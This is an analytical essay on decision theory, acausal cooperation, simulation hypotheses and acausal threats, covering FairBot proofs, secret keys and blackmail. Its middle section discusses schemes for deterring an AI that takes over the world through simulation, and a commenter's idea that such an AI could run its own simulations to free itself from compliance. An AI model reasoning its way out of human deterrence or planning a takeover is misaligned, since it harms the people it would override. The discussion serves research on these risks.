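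Even a small chance of deviating at random is harmful when a good outcome requires everyone to make the same choice. In a game that Hofstadter credits to Bob Wolf, twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who didn't push get nothing. If everyone has an independent 1% chance of pushing, each player's expected payoff drops from $1,000 to about $819.

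Doubt can then reinforce itself, because a player who notices that she is tempted to push has evidence that the others are tempted too, which makes pushing more attractive. Once she thinks each of the others has more than about an 11.4% chance of pushing, she does better to push and take the safe $100. The players may slip independently, but the harm comes from the correlation between their temptations.

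### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's idea of cooperating with distant civilisations whose decisions resemble ours is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats it as a bargaining problem between players of different types, where a type is a set of values and circumstances. The players never meet, so each has only beliefs about how common the types are.

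In a world with two types, let b be Alice's belief that any other player belongs to the type that doesn't share her values. If there are very many players, she can neglect the effect of her own action and consider only what her choice indicates about everyone else. A compromise benefits her type if

b × (gain from each player of the other type) ≥ (1 − b) × (loss from each player of her own type)

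The loss appears because players who share Alice's values also compromise, and so do less for those values. If a favour takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver, the condition is 3b ≥ 1 − b, so b must be at least 1/4.

Suppose every player tosses a private coin and joins the compromise with probability p. Both sides of the inequality are multiplied by p, so the condition doesn't change, but everyone's expected gain is p times what it was. The coins add little uncertainty because they average out over a large population. If a million agents toss fair coins, the share who do the favour will be between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time.

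One of Treutlein's results might seem to point the other way. He represents acausal cooperation with a dependency equilibrium, in which players' actions may be correlated and each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. But Treutlein proves that if the actions are independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In his model, when each agent's utility is the sum of different players' contributions, agents in a Nash equilibrium ignore each other and pursue their own values.

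Private coins make the final actions independent once everyone's odds are known. If the players chose only those actions, the theorem would rule out the cooperation. In Treutlein's bargaining model, however, they can choose from a continuous range of options, including the odds with which they randomise. The theorem's options can therefore be these odds, and Alice's coin doesn't make her odds independent of anyone else's.

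It is less clear that agents with different values choose alike in the first place. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that humans and early AI systems should act on evidential cooperation. He suspects that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues for much the same conclusion, though its author considers DiGiovanni's version better.

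If DiGiovanni is right, much of the benefit disappears. Treutlein suggests that doubts about similarity can be included in the players' beliefs about types, so a weak correlation with the other type works like a low b. In one of his examples, two types with equal resources can invest in either type's goals, with diminishing returns. If returns follow a square root, the best even-handed compromise raises each type's expected utility by

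√(1 + (b/(1 − b))²) − 1

The gain is about 41% at b = 1/2, 5% at b = 1/4 and 0.6% at b = 1/10. A fair coin would only halve it, leaving about 21% at b = 1/2. Gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Either way, an agent deciding whether such cooperation concerns her should probably worry more about whom she is correlated with than about her coin.

### Agreement by proof

A partner who doesn't share Alice's reasoning can still reason about her program without running it. This helps when each agent wants to predict the other. If Bob and Alice simulate each other, his simulation has to contain her simulation of him, which contains another simulation of her, and so on, unless they have a rule for stopping. A proof avoids this regress because it is a finite text in which a statement can refer to itself without containing a copy of itself.

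In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), two programs read each other's code and then play the same prisoner's dilemma as the twins, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An earlier proposal was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs can cooperate, but they defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches all mathematical proofs up to some maximum length for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

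Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The copies cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. Let C be the statement that both copies cooperate.

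1. If C has a proof short enough for the search, both copies will find it and cooperate. Anyone can establish this from the code, so there is a proof that if C has a short proof, then C is true.
2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a short proof, then C is true".
3. Suppose S has a short proof. Checking that proof step by step yields another short proof, which establishes that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a short proof of C, so by step 1 both copies cooperate.
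4. Step 3 has established that if S has a short proof, then C is true. That is equivalent to S, so the argument so far is a proof of S.
5. If the search limit is large, this proof of S counts as short. By step 3, both copies cooperate.

"Short" stands for several different limits here, and Critch showed that they are compatible. The length of the proof of S needs to grow only about as fast as the number of digits in the search limit, so the proof fits easily when the limit is large enough. The original theorem put no limit on the length of proofs, and no real program could search through proofs of unlimited length.

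Critch proves that any two programs, even if they aren't copies, will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and if both search far enough. If the proof system proves only true statements, an opponent can't exploit FairBot by defecting, because FairBot won't find a proof that the opponent cooperates.

Critch also uses the result against causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots print their answers in separate rooms at the same time. Neither printout affects the other, so a causal decision theorist might recommend printing "defect" and collecting 3. But no program can collect 3 from FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

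Two programs that can read each other's code have an easier task than Alice and a disconnected partner such as Bob. Bob would have to guess what kind of program Alice is and prove something about all programs of that kind. Critch's theorem helps a little, because it depends on a general property of the programs and not on how their designers wrote them. Searching for proofs can also take impractically long, and simulators can avoid an endless regress of simulations, for example by sometimes cooperating without running another one.

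### A proof that covers every key

Critch does not discuss secret keys, so the following extension of his argument is original. Suppose Bob knows all of Alice's program except her key K. He can't prove anything about her particular key, but he may be able to prove this:

For every key K, Alice cooperates with Bob.

If Alice uses her key K only to encrypt her files, the proof is easy. Bob reads her program and sees that K doesn't affect the part that decides whether to cooperate, so he doesn't need to know K or try any of its 2¹²⁸ possible values.

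The statement also works in the FairBot argument. Suppose Alice cooperates, whatever her key, if she finds a proof that Bob will, and Bob cooperates if he finds a proof that she will under every key. Let C be the statement that Bob cooperates and that Alice cooperates under every key. If C has a short enough proof, Bob finds a proof of the part about Alice, and she finds a proof of the part about Bob whatever her key is. Both therefore cooperate whatever her key is, so C is true. This implication is step 1 of the argument above, and the remaining steps follow as before, so the secret key doesn't change the outcome.

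One general proof yields a proof for each key. Critch shows that if a statement about all numbers has a proof of a given length, then the statement for any particular number has a proof at most about twice as long, plus a constant and the number of digits in that number. Alice could write out the proof for her own key with about 128 extra binary digits. Bob doesn't need that proof, because the general one already covers her.

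The outcome changes if the key decides what Alice does. Suppose that when she finds a proof that Bob will cooperate, she cooperates under 90% of the keys and defects under the rest. It is then false that she cooperates under every key, so a sound proof system can't prove it. If Bob requires that proof before cooperating, he defects. Alice then finds no proof that he will cooperate, so she defects too, and both get 1 instead of 2.

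Bob's demand is much stricter than a test by simulation. Alice would fail it if she defected under just one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, even though she would be practically certain to cooperate.

He could instead look for a weaker proof, that Alice cooperates under at least 90% of the keys if he cooperates. He then expects 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from cooperating, compared with 1 if both defect, and she expects 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.1. Her key lowers his confidence that she will cooperate from 100% to 90% and his expected payoff from 2 to 1.8, but he still has a good reason to cooperate. He loses that reason if she cooperates under only half of the keys, because he then expects 1 either way. With these payoffs, one half is the c/b threshold from the previous section.

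How easily Bob can prove such a percentage depends on Alice's design. If she reads 32 fresh random bits as a fraction and cooperates when the fraction is below 0.9, he can count the strings that make her cooperate with simple arithmetic. If she computes the fraction from her key with a pseudorandom function, there may be no short proof of exactly how many keys lead to cooperation, but he can still estimate the percentage by sampling.

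## Can a secret key show an agent that it is not the simulation?

Bob can also influence Alice by making her doubt that she is real. If he simulates many agents like her and rewards those that do what he wants, she may comply in case she is one of them. She hopes her key can tell her whether she is.

### Influence without an exact copy

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed a scheme of this kind to discourage an AI that takes over the world from killing everyone. If humanity avoids this fate and goes on to control many stars, it could simulate civilisations that are about to fail. A simulated AI that takes over would get ten real planets if it leaves its humans alive and, before trying to find out whether it is in a simulation, binds itself to keep doing so. Otherwise the best it can expect is a server to run on. A real AI that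 can't tell whether it is in a simulation then has a reason to spare real humans.

Suppose that sparing them means giving up one planet. If the AI thinks it is simulated with probability s, it should comply when

10s > 1 − s

so s has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. If one civilisation in ten succeeds and runs a single simulation, there is one simulated takeover for every nine real ones. That makes s 10%, which is enough. Wei Dai, a decision theorist who commented on the post, objected that people today can't bind their descendants to run the scheme. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that they will, each successful civilisation would have to plan two simulations to produce about the same odds.

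The simulators can change what the real AI does without copying it or knowing anything about it in particular. In a comment, Matolcsi imagines two AI systems, one real and one simulated, with different code, histories and worlds. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is simulated but not which, so each expects to gain 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 planets by giving one up.

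Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. He was criticising the blogger Scott Alexander's account of civilisations in separate universes that simulate each other and come to share values. Matolcsi's example suggests that imperfections alone don't prevent such trade, as long as the simulated agent can't detect them.

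### The key cancels out

Suppose Bob runs three simulated Alices for every real one. Before she looks at her key, Alice thinks she is 75% likely to be simulated, which is odds of 3 to 1. Her key has 128 random bits. Bob doesn't know it, so he gives each copy a random key of its own. Alice now reads her key, k. By Bayes' theorem, her odds of being simulated become

3 × P(k | simulated) / P(k | real) = 3 × 2⁻¹²⁸ / 2⁻¹²⁸ = 3

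The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Here it equals 1 for a key of any length, so the key is no evidence about whether the agent is the simulation.

Alice cannot conclude that she is real from the numerator alone, which is the 2⁻¹²⁸ chance that a copy would carry her key. The real Alice was equally unlikely to draw that key. Every simulated Alice could make the same argument from her own key, and she would be wrong.

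Alice learns something only if Bob is careless about the keys. The table assumes that her key isn't all zeros.

| How Bob supplies the copies' keys | Chance of Alice's key if she is simulated | Chance of it if she is real | Chance that she is simulated, given her key |
|---|---|---|---|
| He draws each one at random | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 75% |
| He draws half at random and sets half to all zeros | 2⁻¹²⁹ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 60% |
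| He sets them all to zeros | 0 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 0% |
| He steals the real key and gives it to every copy | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 75% |

Drawing 128 random bits takes almost no effort, so Alice shouldn't count on a simulator being too careless to do it. As the last row shows, keeping the key secret makes no difference to how sure she can be that she is real, although Bob could foresee her actions if he knew it.

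Now suppose Alice doesn't know how many simulations Bob runs, and thinks he is equally likely to run three copies of her or none. If she treats her evidence as the fact that at least one agent holds key k, that evidence is almost four times as likely when four agents draw keys as when one does, so she raises the probability that Bob runs copies from 50% to about 80%. If she instead asks how likely she was to draw k, given that she is one of the agents, the answer is the same in both cases, so her estimate doesn't change. Philosophers disagree about how to treat this kind of evidence, but under either method, the key doesn't make her more confident that she is real.

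### Does the key have to work?

Alice can't rule out being a copy by checking that her key opens letters she encrypted last year. Bob can choose a copy's key first and then encrypt the letters with it, so the copy's test succeeds too.

PreDCA is Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI system that has to work out who its user is. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022) discusses weaknesses of the proposal, including the worry that a distant simulator could mislead the system. Kosoy replied with a more general point about simulations. A simulation has to imitate reality as the system understands it, she argued, because otherwise the system's observations would refute the idea that it is simulated. The simulator therefore has to compute every part of the world that the system can see.

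This is a real burden on Bob, but the key adds little to it. He has to give a copy some key and make it consistent with everything else she can see, but it doesn't have to match a key she can't see in another world. He can also leave details unspecified where she isn't looking.

Bob may not even have to make the visible details fit. *karma tests in logical counterfactual simulations* proposes rewarding simulated agents that treat weaker ones kindly. Its simulators can edit the agents' beliefs so that the simulation seems consistent down to the smallest details even if it isn't. A copy of Alice might then be certain that her key had opened letters that never existed. But the more Bob interferes with a copy's thinking, the less he learns about how the real Alice would choose.

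### Do the simulators know enough history?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory* and comments on LessWrong as So8res, had a different objection to Matolcsi's scheme. A civilisation that survived can't look up how others failed. It has to guess which AI systems arose elsewhere and what they wanted, so it will offer many rewards that no real AI would care about. Soares claimed that the amount distant civilisations can pay one particular AI falls in proportion to

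2⁻ᴺ

where N is the excess entropy of their model, meaning the number of bits by which their uncertainty exceeds the uncertainty in the true distribution. If N is 10, only about a thousandth of what they spend reaches its target.

He applied the same factor to the AI's beliefs. He argued that if the AI gives probability p to being real, it should give only about p × 2⁻ᴺ to being in one of these simulations. To make it doubt that it is real, the simulators would need to run about 2ᴺ simulations, and they wouldn't have enough planets to give ten to each of that many AI systems.

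Soares compared their problem to describing the gas in a chamber. All the gas was in one corner long ago and has since spread out. Anyone who knows the pressure and temperature can write down a plausible arrangement of the molecules. But if time ran backwards from that arrangement, the gas would almost certainly not gather in the corner.

Suppose there are 100 molecules and the corner took up an eighth of the chamber. Someone who ignores the gas's history has 3 extra bits of uncertainty about each molecule, or 300 bits for the whole gas. A plausible arrangement therefore has a chance of about 2⁻³⁰⁰ of tracing back to the corner. Guessing how the gas looked ten minutes ago and running the simulation forward from there hardly helps, because the gas had already spread out by then. Soares thought the simulators were in the same position. They could easily produce plausible histories, but to produce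 only those that physics allows, they might have to start from the big bang.

### The two-thirds example

Matolcsi replied that the AI, like the simulators, can't compute which worlds follow from the big bang. If the details of its world had only a 2⁻ᴺ chance of appearing in a simulation, then as far as it can tell, they also had only a 2⁻ᴺ chance of appearing in reality, so the two factors cancel.

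He gave an example in which half of all civilisations succeed in building a safe AI and each of these runs two simulations of an AI taking over. Among 100 civilisations, there are 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones. An AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

The AI will know much more, such as the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have and who ran the company that built it. Some of these facts might be very unusual in real worlds. But if the AI can't tell which ones, it should consider each fact equally likely under both hypotheses and still think it is 2/3 likely to be simulated. For the same reason, Alice's key isn't evidence either way.

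### Which explanation is shorter?

Another commenter, dxu, thought Matolcsi's reply would fail for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ. To produce the AI's observations, a program can compute the quantum multiverse and pick out the branch where the AI lives. If the AI is simulated, the program must pick out a branch with a spacefaring civilisation and then one of that civilisation's simulations. dxu argued that this extra step makes the program longer, so the AI should give it less weight.

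Matolcsi answered that both programs have to specify a planet, either the one where the AI was built or the one where the computer simulating it stands, and that the two addresses should be about equally long. Soares accepted this for simulators who could run only one simulation. But if they could have run any of 2ᴺ simulations, specifying which one the AI is in takes N more bits.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses a related dispute about whether distant simulators could manipulate an agent that uses Solomonoff induction. The post quotes an argument by Wei Dai about two universes with the same laws of physics and different starting conditions. The agent lives in one of them, and a civilisation in the other runs a trillion simulations of the agent's world. These are the two descriptions of where the agent is:

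- If it is real: the laws, its own universe's starting conditions and the address of its planet.
- If it is simulated: the same laws, the other universe's starting conditions and the address of the simulation.

Dai considers these nearly equal in length because the program doesn't need to describe the simulators or their technology, which evolve from the starting conditions. The trillion simulations then far outweigh the one real planet. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so each simulation's description could be almost 40 bits longer than the real planet's before the odds became even.

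The post concludes that this argument has no obvious logical flaw but demands a lot of the simulators' universe. That universe must have simple physics, intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, and its inhabitants must have great computing power and want to influence other universes. The post tentatively suggests that such manipulation probably isn't a problem in practice.

### How the exchange ended

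Matolcsi offered to bet Soares $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. They never held the vote, because Matolcsi persuaded Soares on two points while they were working out the terms.

The simulators can search their own region of space for a planet where life has evolved, hide from its inhabitants, and wait until someone there is about to launch a dangerous AI. This gives them a sample produced by real physics, so they don't have to guess which histories are real, and N can be close to zero.

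An AI should accept the offer, even if N is large, as long as the simulations are convincing and it can't predict any difference between what real and simulated AI systems want. If AI systems accept, they control more of the multiverse as a group, so each can expect to control more.

Soares called his own argument that simulators couldn't concentrate on sufficiently real AI systems "straightforwardly incorrect". He still thought the disguise was pointless, because the simulators could introduce themselves to a real AI and buy the surviving inhabitants from it.

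Later dxu objected that most of the histories simulators could imagine happen nowhere in reality, and that an ideal reasoner would recognise a history that physics really produces and conclude that it was real. Soares agreed that it would be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence with an invented history, and that simulators who couldn't would have much less to offer. But he thought this hardly mattered if they could use real planets instead. The 2⁻ᴺ penalty therefore applies only if the simulators have to invent history and the agent is clever enough to notice.

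### What both sides imply for a key

Neither Soares nor Matolcsi discussed secret keys, so the following inference is original. Let h be everything Alice knows about the history of her world and k her key. Together they multiply her odds of being simulated by

[P(h | simulated) / P(h | real)] × [P(k | h, simulated) / P(k | h, real)]

On Soares's original argument, the history bracket could be as small as 2⁻ᴺ. But the key bracket for a random n-bit key is 2⁻ⁿ/2⁻ⁿ = 1. The key adds n bits of entropy to both the simulators' model and the true distribution, so the excess stays at N. If Matolcsi is right, the history bracket is also 1 for an agent that can't recognise a real history. Either way, Alice learns nothing from the key about whether she is real.

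Structured facts about history may be better evidence than secret keys. Suppose real fossils follow a pattern that Bob doesn't know about, and each of 20 independent details appears only half as often in his simulations as in nature. If Alice finds all 20 details, her odds of being simulated fall by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. But she would need to know what real fossils should look like, and if she is simulated, Bob wrote the textbooks she would learn this from.

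The inference also depends on where the key came from. If Alice's designers used thermal noise in a classical world, a reasoner who could compute that world from its beginning would be certain to get Alice's key if she was real. A simulator who invented keys would have only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing it, so the key would be overwhelming evidence that she was real. If the designers instead measured a quantum event, nothing in the earlier history settled the result. That protects the key better, but the key bracket is then 1, so the key no longer provides this evidence.

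Alice can't carry out the computation, so the noise looks like coin tosses to her whichever source her designers used. Soares remarked that there is still no good theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason about facts it can't compute. Without such a theory, it is hard to say whether Alice should give any weight to evidence that only an ideal reasoner could read.

### When a key could help

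A key would be useful if Bob had to run Alice's program unchanged. In the following design, which is also original, Alice's designers put a fingerprint of her key in her program. They compute it with a one-way function, which is easy to apply to a key but impractical to reverse. Whenever Alice starts up, she checks her key against the fingerprint. Bob has her program but not her key, and he would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a key that passes. If he can't alter the program and doesn't have that much computing power, the check fails in every simulation. An Alice whose key passes therefore knows that she is real and can ignore his rewards.

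But Bob can alter the program by inventing a key, computing its fingerprint and writing both into the copy. The simulated Alice could look for another record of her fingerprint, but Bob controls every record she can consult. The change doesn't hinder him, because he can influence the real Alice without an exact copy. If Bob is a distant partner who has never heard of Alice, he doesn't know her real fingerprint and would have to invent one anyway.

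Bob does need Alice's real key if he wants to predict her exact action, or if he can deliver his reward only to someone who holds the key. Even then, a large enough multiverse might contain a copy of Alice with the right key. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, avturchin imagines people in many branches who each try to recreate a particular dead person from random data. Nearly every attempt produces the wrong person, but somebody in another branch may have been trying to recreate that person. Similarly, if 2¹²⁸ simulators each draw a 128-bit key at random, Alice's key turns up once on average, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them draws it.

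A key can also help if it connects Alice to something the simulator doesn't control. Suppose her friend Carol has a copy of the key and asks her each morning for a code computed from it. If Bob simulates Alice but lets the simulated Alice talk to the real Carol, she will give the wrong code and Carol can tell her so. But a distant Bob has no link to the real Carol, so he simulates her too and gives both simulations the same invented key, so the codes match.

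Alice may do better to change her prior or the stakes, as Armstrong's weights for realistic worlds do. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that an AI could outnumber the simulators. Suppose humanity has a small chance p of winning and would then run m simulations. If the AI wins instead, it can run

m × p / p′

simulations in which its younger self is free to pursue its own goals. The younger self can then be about 1 − p′ confident that it has no need to comply. If p is 1%, m is a million and p′ is 0.1%, this takes 10 million simulations. Matolcsi replied that the AI would also have to match humanity's payments. Some people would give far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that just wants as many planets as possible would not.

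### Simulations run for trade

The number of simulations Alice should expect depends on why anyone would run them. Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that our world is exactly what an acausal trader would simulate, because it exists just before civilisation can lock in deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment or social science would contain information that traders want, such as who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. The simulation's owner could sell this information to traders in the same universe, who would then run fewer simulations of their own.

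Commenters objected that people produce information useful to others much more often than they sell it. They also argued that someone who runs simulations for fun might repeat an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result, which would make the information less valuable to traders. One commenter added that nobody has a decision theory reliable enough to establish that acausal trade happens. The reply was that trade based on simulations can work even among causal decision theorists.

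A trader of this kind needs only the odds for agents like Alice, so it doesn't need her real key. One commenter pointed out that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders have to sample and rely on statistics. That tempts each civilisation to free-ride by accepting benefits from traders who never simulated it and giving nothing back.

Another comment answered that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each will be simulated a million times on average. Traders could then reward only the civilisations that, when simulated, reward the ones they simulate in turn. To free-ride safely under this rule, Alice would have to be generous in simulations but selfish in reality. Her key can't help her do that, because a simulated Alice would have an invented key that looks just as genuine to her.

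## Does secrecy deter threats or invite them?

The simulators in the last section mostly offered rewards, but Bob could threaten Alice instead. She is then safest if he expects her to refuse. Secrecy can stop him from predicting her response, which helps her if she would give in but hurts her if she would refuse.

### When a threat pays

Suppose Bob gains g if Alice gives in to a threat and loses c if she refuses, because he then has to carry it out. He has bound himself to do so, since otherwise she could ignore him. If all he knows is that she gives in with probability p, he expects

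pg − (1 − p)c

from threatening her. The threat therefore pays when

p > c/(g + c)

With g = 10 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This derivation and the examples below that apply it are original. The threshold differs from the c/b threshold for offers because Bob loses c on a favour however Alice's coin lands, but loses c on a punishment only if she refuses.

If Bob can foresee her exact action, he threatens her only when she will give in. He never has to punish her, so his expected gain is pg, and he benefits from making threats whenever p is above zero.

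Suppose Alice loses 10 by giving in and would lose 50 if Bob punished her.

| Alice's chance of giving in | Bob's expected gain from a threat if he knows only her odds | Alice's expected loss if he knows only her odds | Alice's expected loss if he foresees her action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

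A private coin protects Alice if she rarely gives in to threats. If she gives in 5% of the time, Bob leaves her alone, although he would threaten her whenever she was going to give in if he could see the coin. At 20%, secrecy hurts her badly, because Bob threatens her every time and has to punish her the four times in five that she refuses. She would be far better off if he could see the coin, because he would then leave her alone whenever she was going to refuse.

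Always refusing works as well as refusing 95% of the time, and it needs no coin. But Alice may have a reason to give in occasionally if some threateners ignore her odds. Suppose one in ten threatens her regardless and the other nine do so only if they expect to gain. By giving in 9% of the time, she cuts her expected loss to the stubborn one from 50 to 46.4. The other nine still leave her alone if they know only her odds. If they could foresee her actions, they would together take 8.1 from her on average, more than twice what she saved.

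### Refusers who look like everyone else

Now suppose Bob can't learn Alice's odds either. He has to treat her as an average member of whatever group he thinks she belongs to. If 20 of the 100 agents in that group always give in and 80 always refuse, the average p is 20%, which is above his threshold.

If Bob could tell the agents apart, he would threaten only the 20 who give in and gain 200. If he can't, he threatens all 100 and gains only 120, because he loses 80 on the agents who refuse. Secrecy therefore reduces his profit, but each refuser loses 50 and those who give in are no better off. An agent who always refuses is safe when Bob can foresee her refusal, and she loses that protection if she hides her policy.

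The result would reverse if there were more than 200 refusers for every 20 who give in, because the average would fall below 1/11 and Bob would threaten nobody. The refusers would then protect the others, much as vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated, and lose nothing by it.

Until then, each refuser has a reason to reveal her policy, but doing so makes matters worse for those who stay hidden. If half of the 80 refusers show Bob that they refuse, the remaining group contains 20 agents who give in and 40 who don't, so the share who give in rises from 20% to 33%.

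A distant Bob has never heard of Alice, so she can't show him anything directly. He can only sort agents into kinds, and he will leave her kind alone if its design makes clear that it will refuse to give in to threats. A secret key doesn't have to obscure this, as long as he can work out that she would refuse no matter what the key is.

### Blackmail that depends on a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would damage both her and Alice. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless Alice wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that Alice will pay.

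Evidential and causal decision theorists pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing a million. A functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. She reasons that if her decision procedure leads to refusal, the blackmailer will have foreseen it and almost certainly won't have sent a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that blackmailers will leave her alone.

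Whether an agent should pay depends on how well the blackmailer can read her. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, while someone who pays always gets a letter and loses $1,000, so refusing is better. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%, but this seems to be a slip, since on their figures the switch comes at 0.1%. An agent who makes herself slightly harder to read could push the error rate past that point, and under the same theory she should then pay.

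Hiding only the outcome deters the blackmailer here. The blackmailer gains $1,000 from a payment and loses $1,000,000 from a refusal, so blackmail is profitable only if Alice pays more than about 99.9% of the time. If she pays 99% of the time and the blackmailer knows only her odds, blackmail loses $9,010 on average. When the outcome is secret, a small chance of refusal is enough to deter a threatener who would suffer badly by carrying out the threat. Acausal threats might lack this safeguard, since a powerful simulator may lose little by punishing.

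*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar case, in which a researcher has the source code of an AI system that trades shares. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, so releasing it is worthwhile for him only if he thinks the system is more than 60% likely to pay. It recommends policy selection, in which an agent chooses the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe and then follows it. The best rule here is to refuse to pay, because a researcher who expects a refusal has no reason to release the virus.

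Uncertainty about being simulated doesn't always favour the threatener. An agent that selects policies acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the real virus or was part of the researcher's prediction. This doubt can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to refuse. Refusing saves the real system at least $100 million if she is the prediction, and loses her an extra $50 million if she is real. If she cares about the real system's money, she should refuse when she thinks the chance that she is the prediction is more than 1/3.

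The paper then supposes that the researcher stole the system's original code and that the system can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal decision theorist won't rewrite itself to refuse payment, because it regards the researcher's copy as a separate agent. It therefore expects the same threat whatever it does and wants to remain able to pay. It might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

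Such an agent would see no point in drawing a new secret key either. A key drawn after the theft would hide the outcome from the researcher, but he could still predict from the old code whether the system would draw one and how likely it would be to pay. A probability below 60% would deter him, but only if the system were willing to adopt it.

### Is it too late to refuse?

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice to refuse blackmail insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer whose predictions are extremely reliable but not perfect. The victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing would send no useful signal. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, and that it is irrelevant that refusers seldom receive such threats, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that neither side can prove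 its judgement from neutral premises.

The two sides also measure success differently. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse face ruin. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because blackmailers avoid them. Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent should consider the lifetime effects, but points out that the benefit goes to agents known to follow functional decision theory.

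His objection is harder to answer when the agent is secretive. If Alice hides her policy, blackmailers threaten her as often as they threaten anyone else, and she suffers the full punishment each time she refuses. She no longer has the lifetime advantage that was supposed to justify refusing.

Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit, so refusing is her best choice even after the threat arrives. Vengefulness, too, deters blackmailers only if they can foresee it.

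The disagreement matters less to Alice's designers if nobody has yet made a prediction about her. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that causal decision theory recommends paying once the threat has arrived but also recommends building agents that refuse. Both camps can therefore advise the designers to make Alice refuse and to make that policy easy to see.

### The steps of an acausal threat

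An ordinary blackmailer can send a letter. A distant one has to rely on a longer chain of events:

1. Alice works out that Bob may exist and what he wants from her.
2. Bob works out how agents like her would respond to his threat.
3. He simulates some of them as hostages and commits himself to mistreating those that refuse.
4. Alice suspects that she is one of the hostages, or cares what happens to them.
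5. She gives in.

The first step is difficult because Bob can't send the real Alice a message. He can't send one to the hostages either, because they would then know they were in a simulation. Alice has to work out his demand by reasoning alone, and she can imagine many other threateners just as easily. One might punish agents for making paperclips, and another for not making them. If she considers the two equally likely and their punishments equally bad, the threats cancel out. Her key makes no difference at this step, though she can protect herself by not studying possible blackmailers closely.

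A key partly blocks the second step, because Bob can no longer predict exactly what the real Alice will do. He can still estimate how likely she is to take each action.

The third step becomes more expensive for Bob if Alice's key decides whether she gives in. Suppose he runs m hostages for every real agent, each with its own random key, and loses c each time he punishes one. Even if the simulations themselves are free, the threat now pays only if

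p > mc/(g + mc)

With three hostages and the numbers from before, the threshold rises from 9% to 23%, and with 100 hostages it rises to 91%. Bob could avoid having to punish anyone by choosing only keys that make the hostages give in. But if Alice foresaw this, she would have nothing to fear from refusing.

Even without a key, Bob has little reason to carry out the punishment, because the real Alice has already made her choice. In 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's basilisk, and *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes him with approval.

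The key doesn't interrupt the fourth step, since a hostage with an invented key finds it just as convincing as Alice finds hers.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* acknowledges an apparent consensus on LessWrong that acausal extortion doesn't work on people, but describes the usual reasons as inconclusive. Showing that one step is difficult doesn't show that it is impossible for every pair of agents. But every step has to succeed for the threat to work. If the first four steps each had an independent, even chance of success, the threat would reach the fifth only 1 time in 16.

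### Threateners have other partners

Critch, whose theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate, doesn't think acausal trade involves any powerful, dangerous ideas that hold up under careful reasoning. He thinks stories about it focus too much on one frightening partner, and that a civilisation that thought it through would ask what many distant civilisations could agree on. These civilisations could reason about each other with proofs, which need far less computation than simulations within simulations, and could support norms by refusing some kinds of trade.

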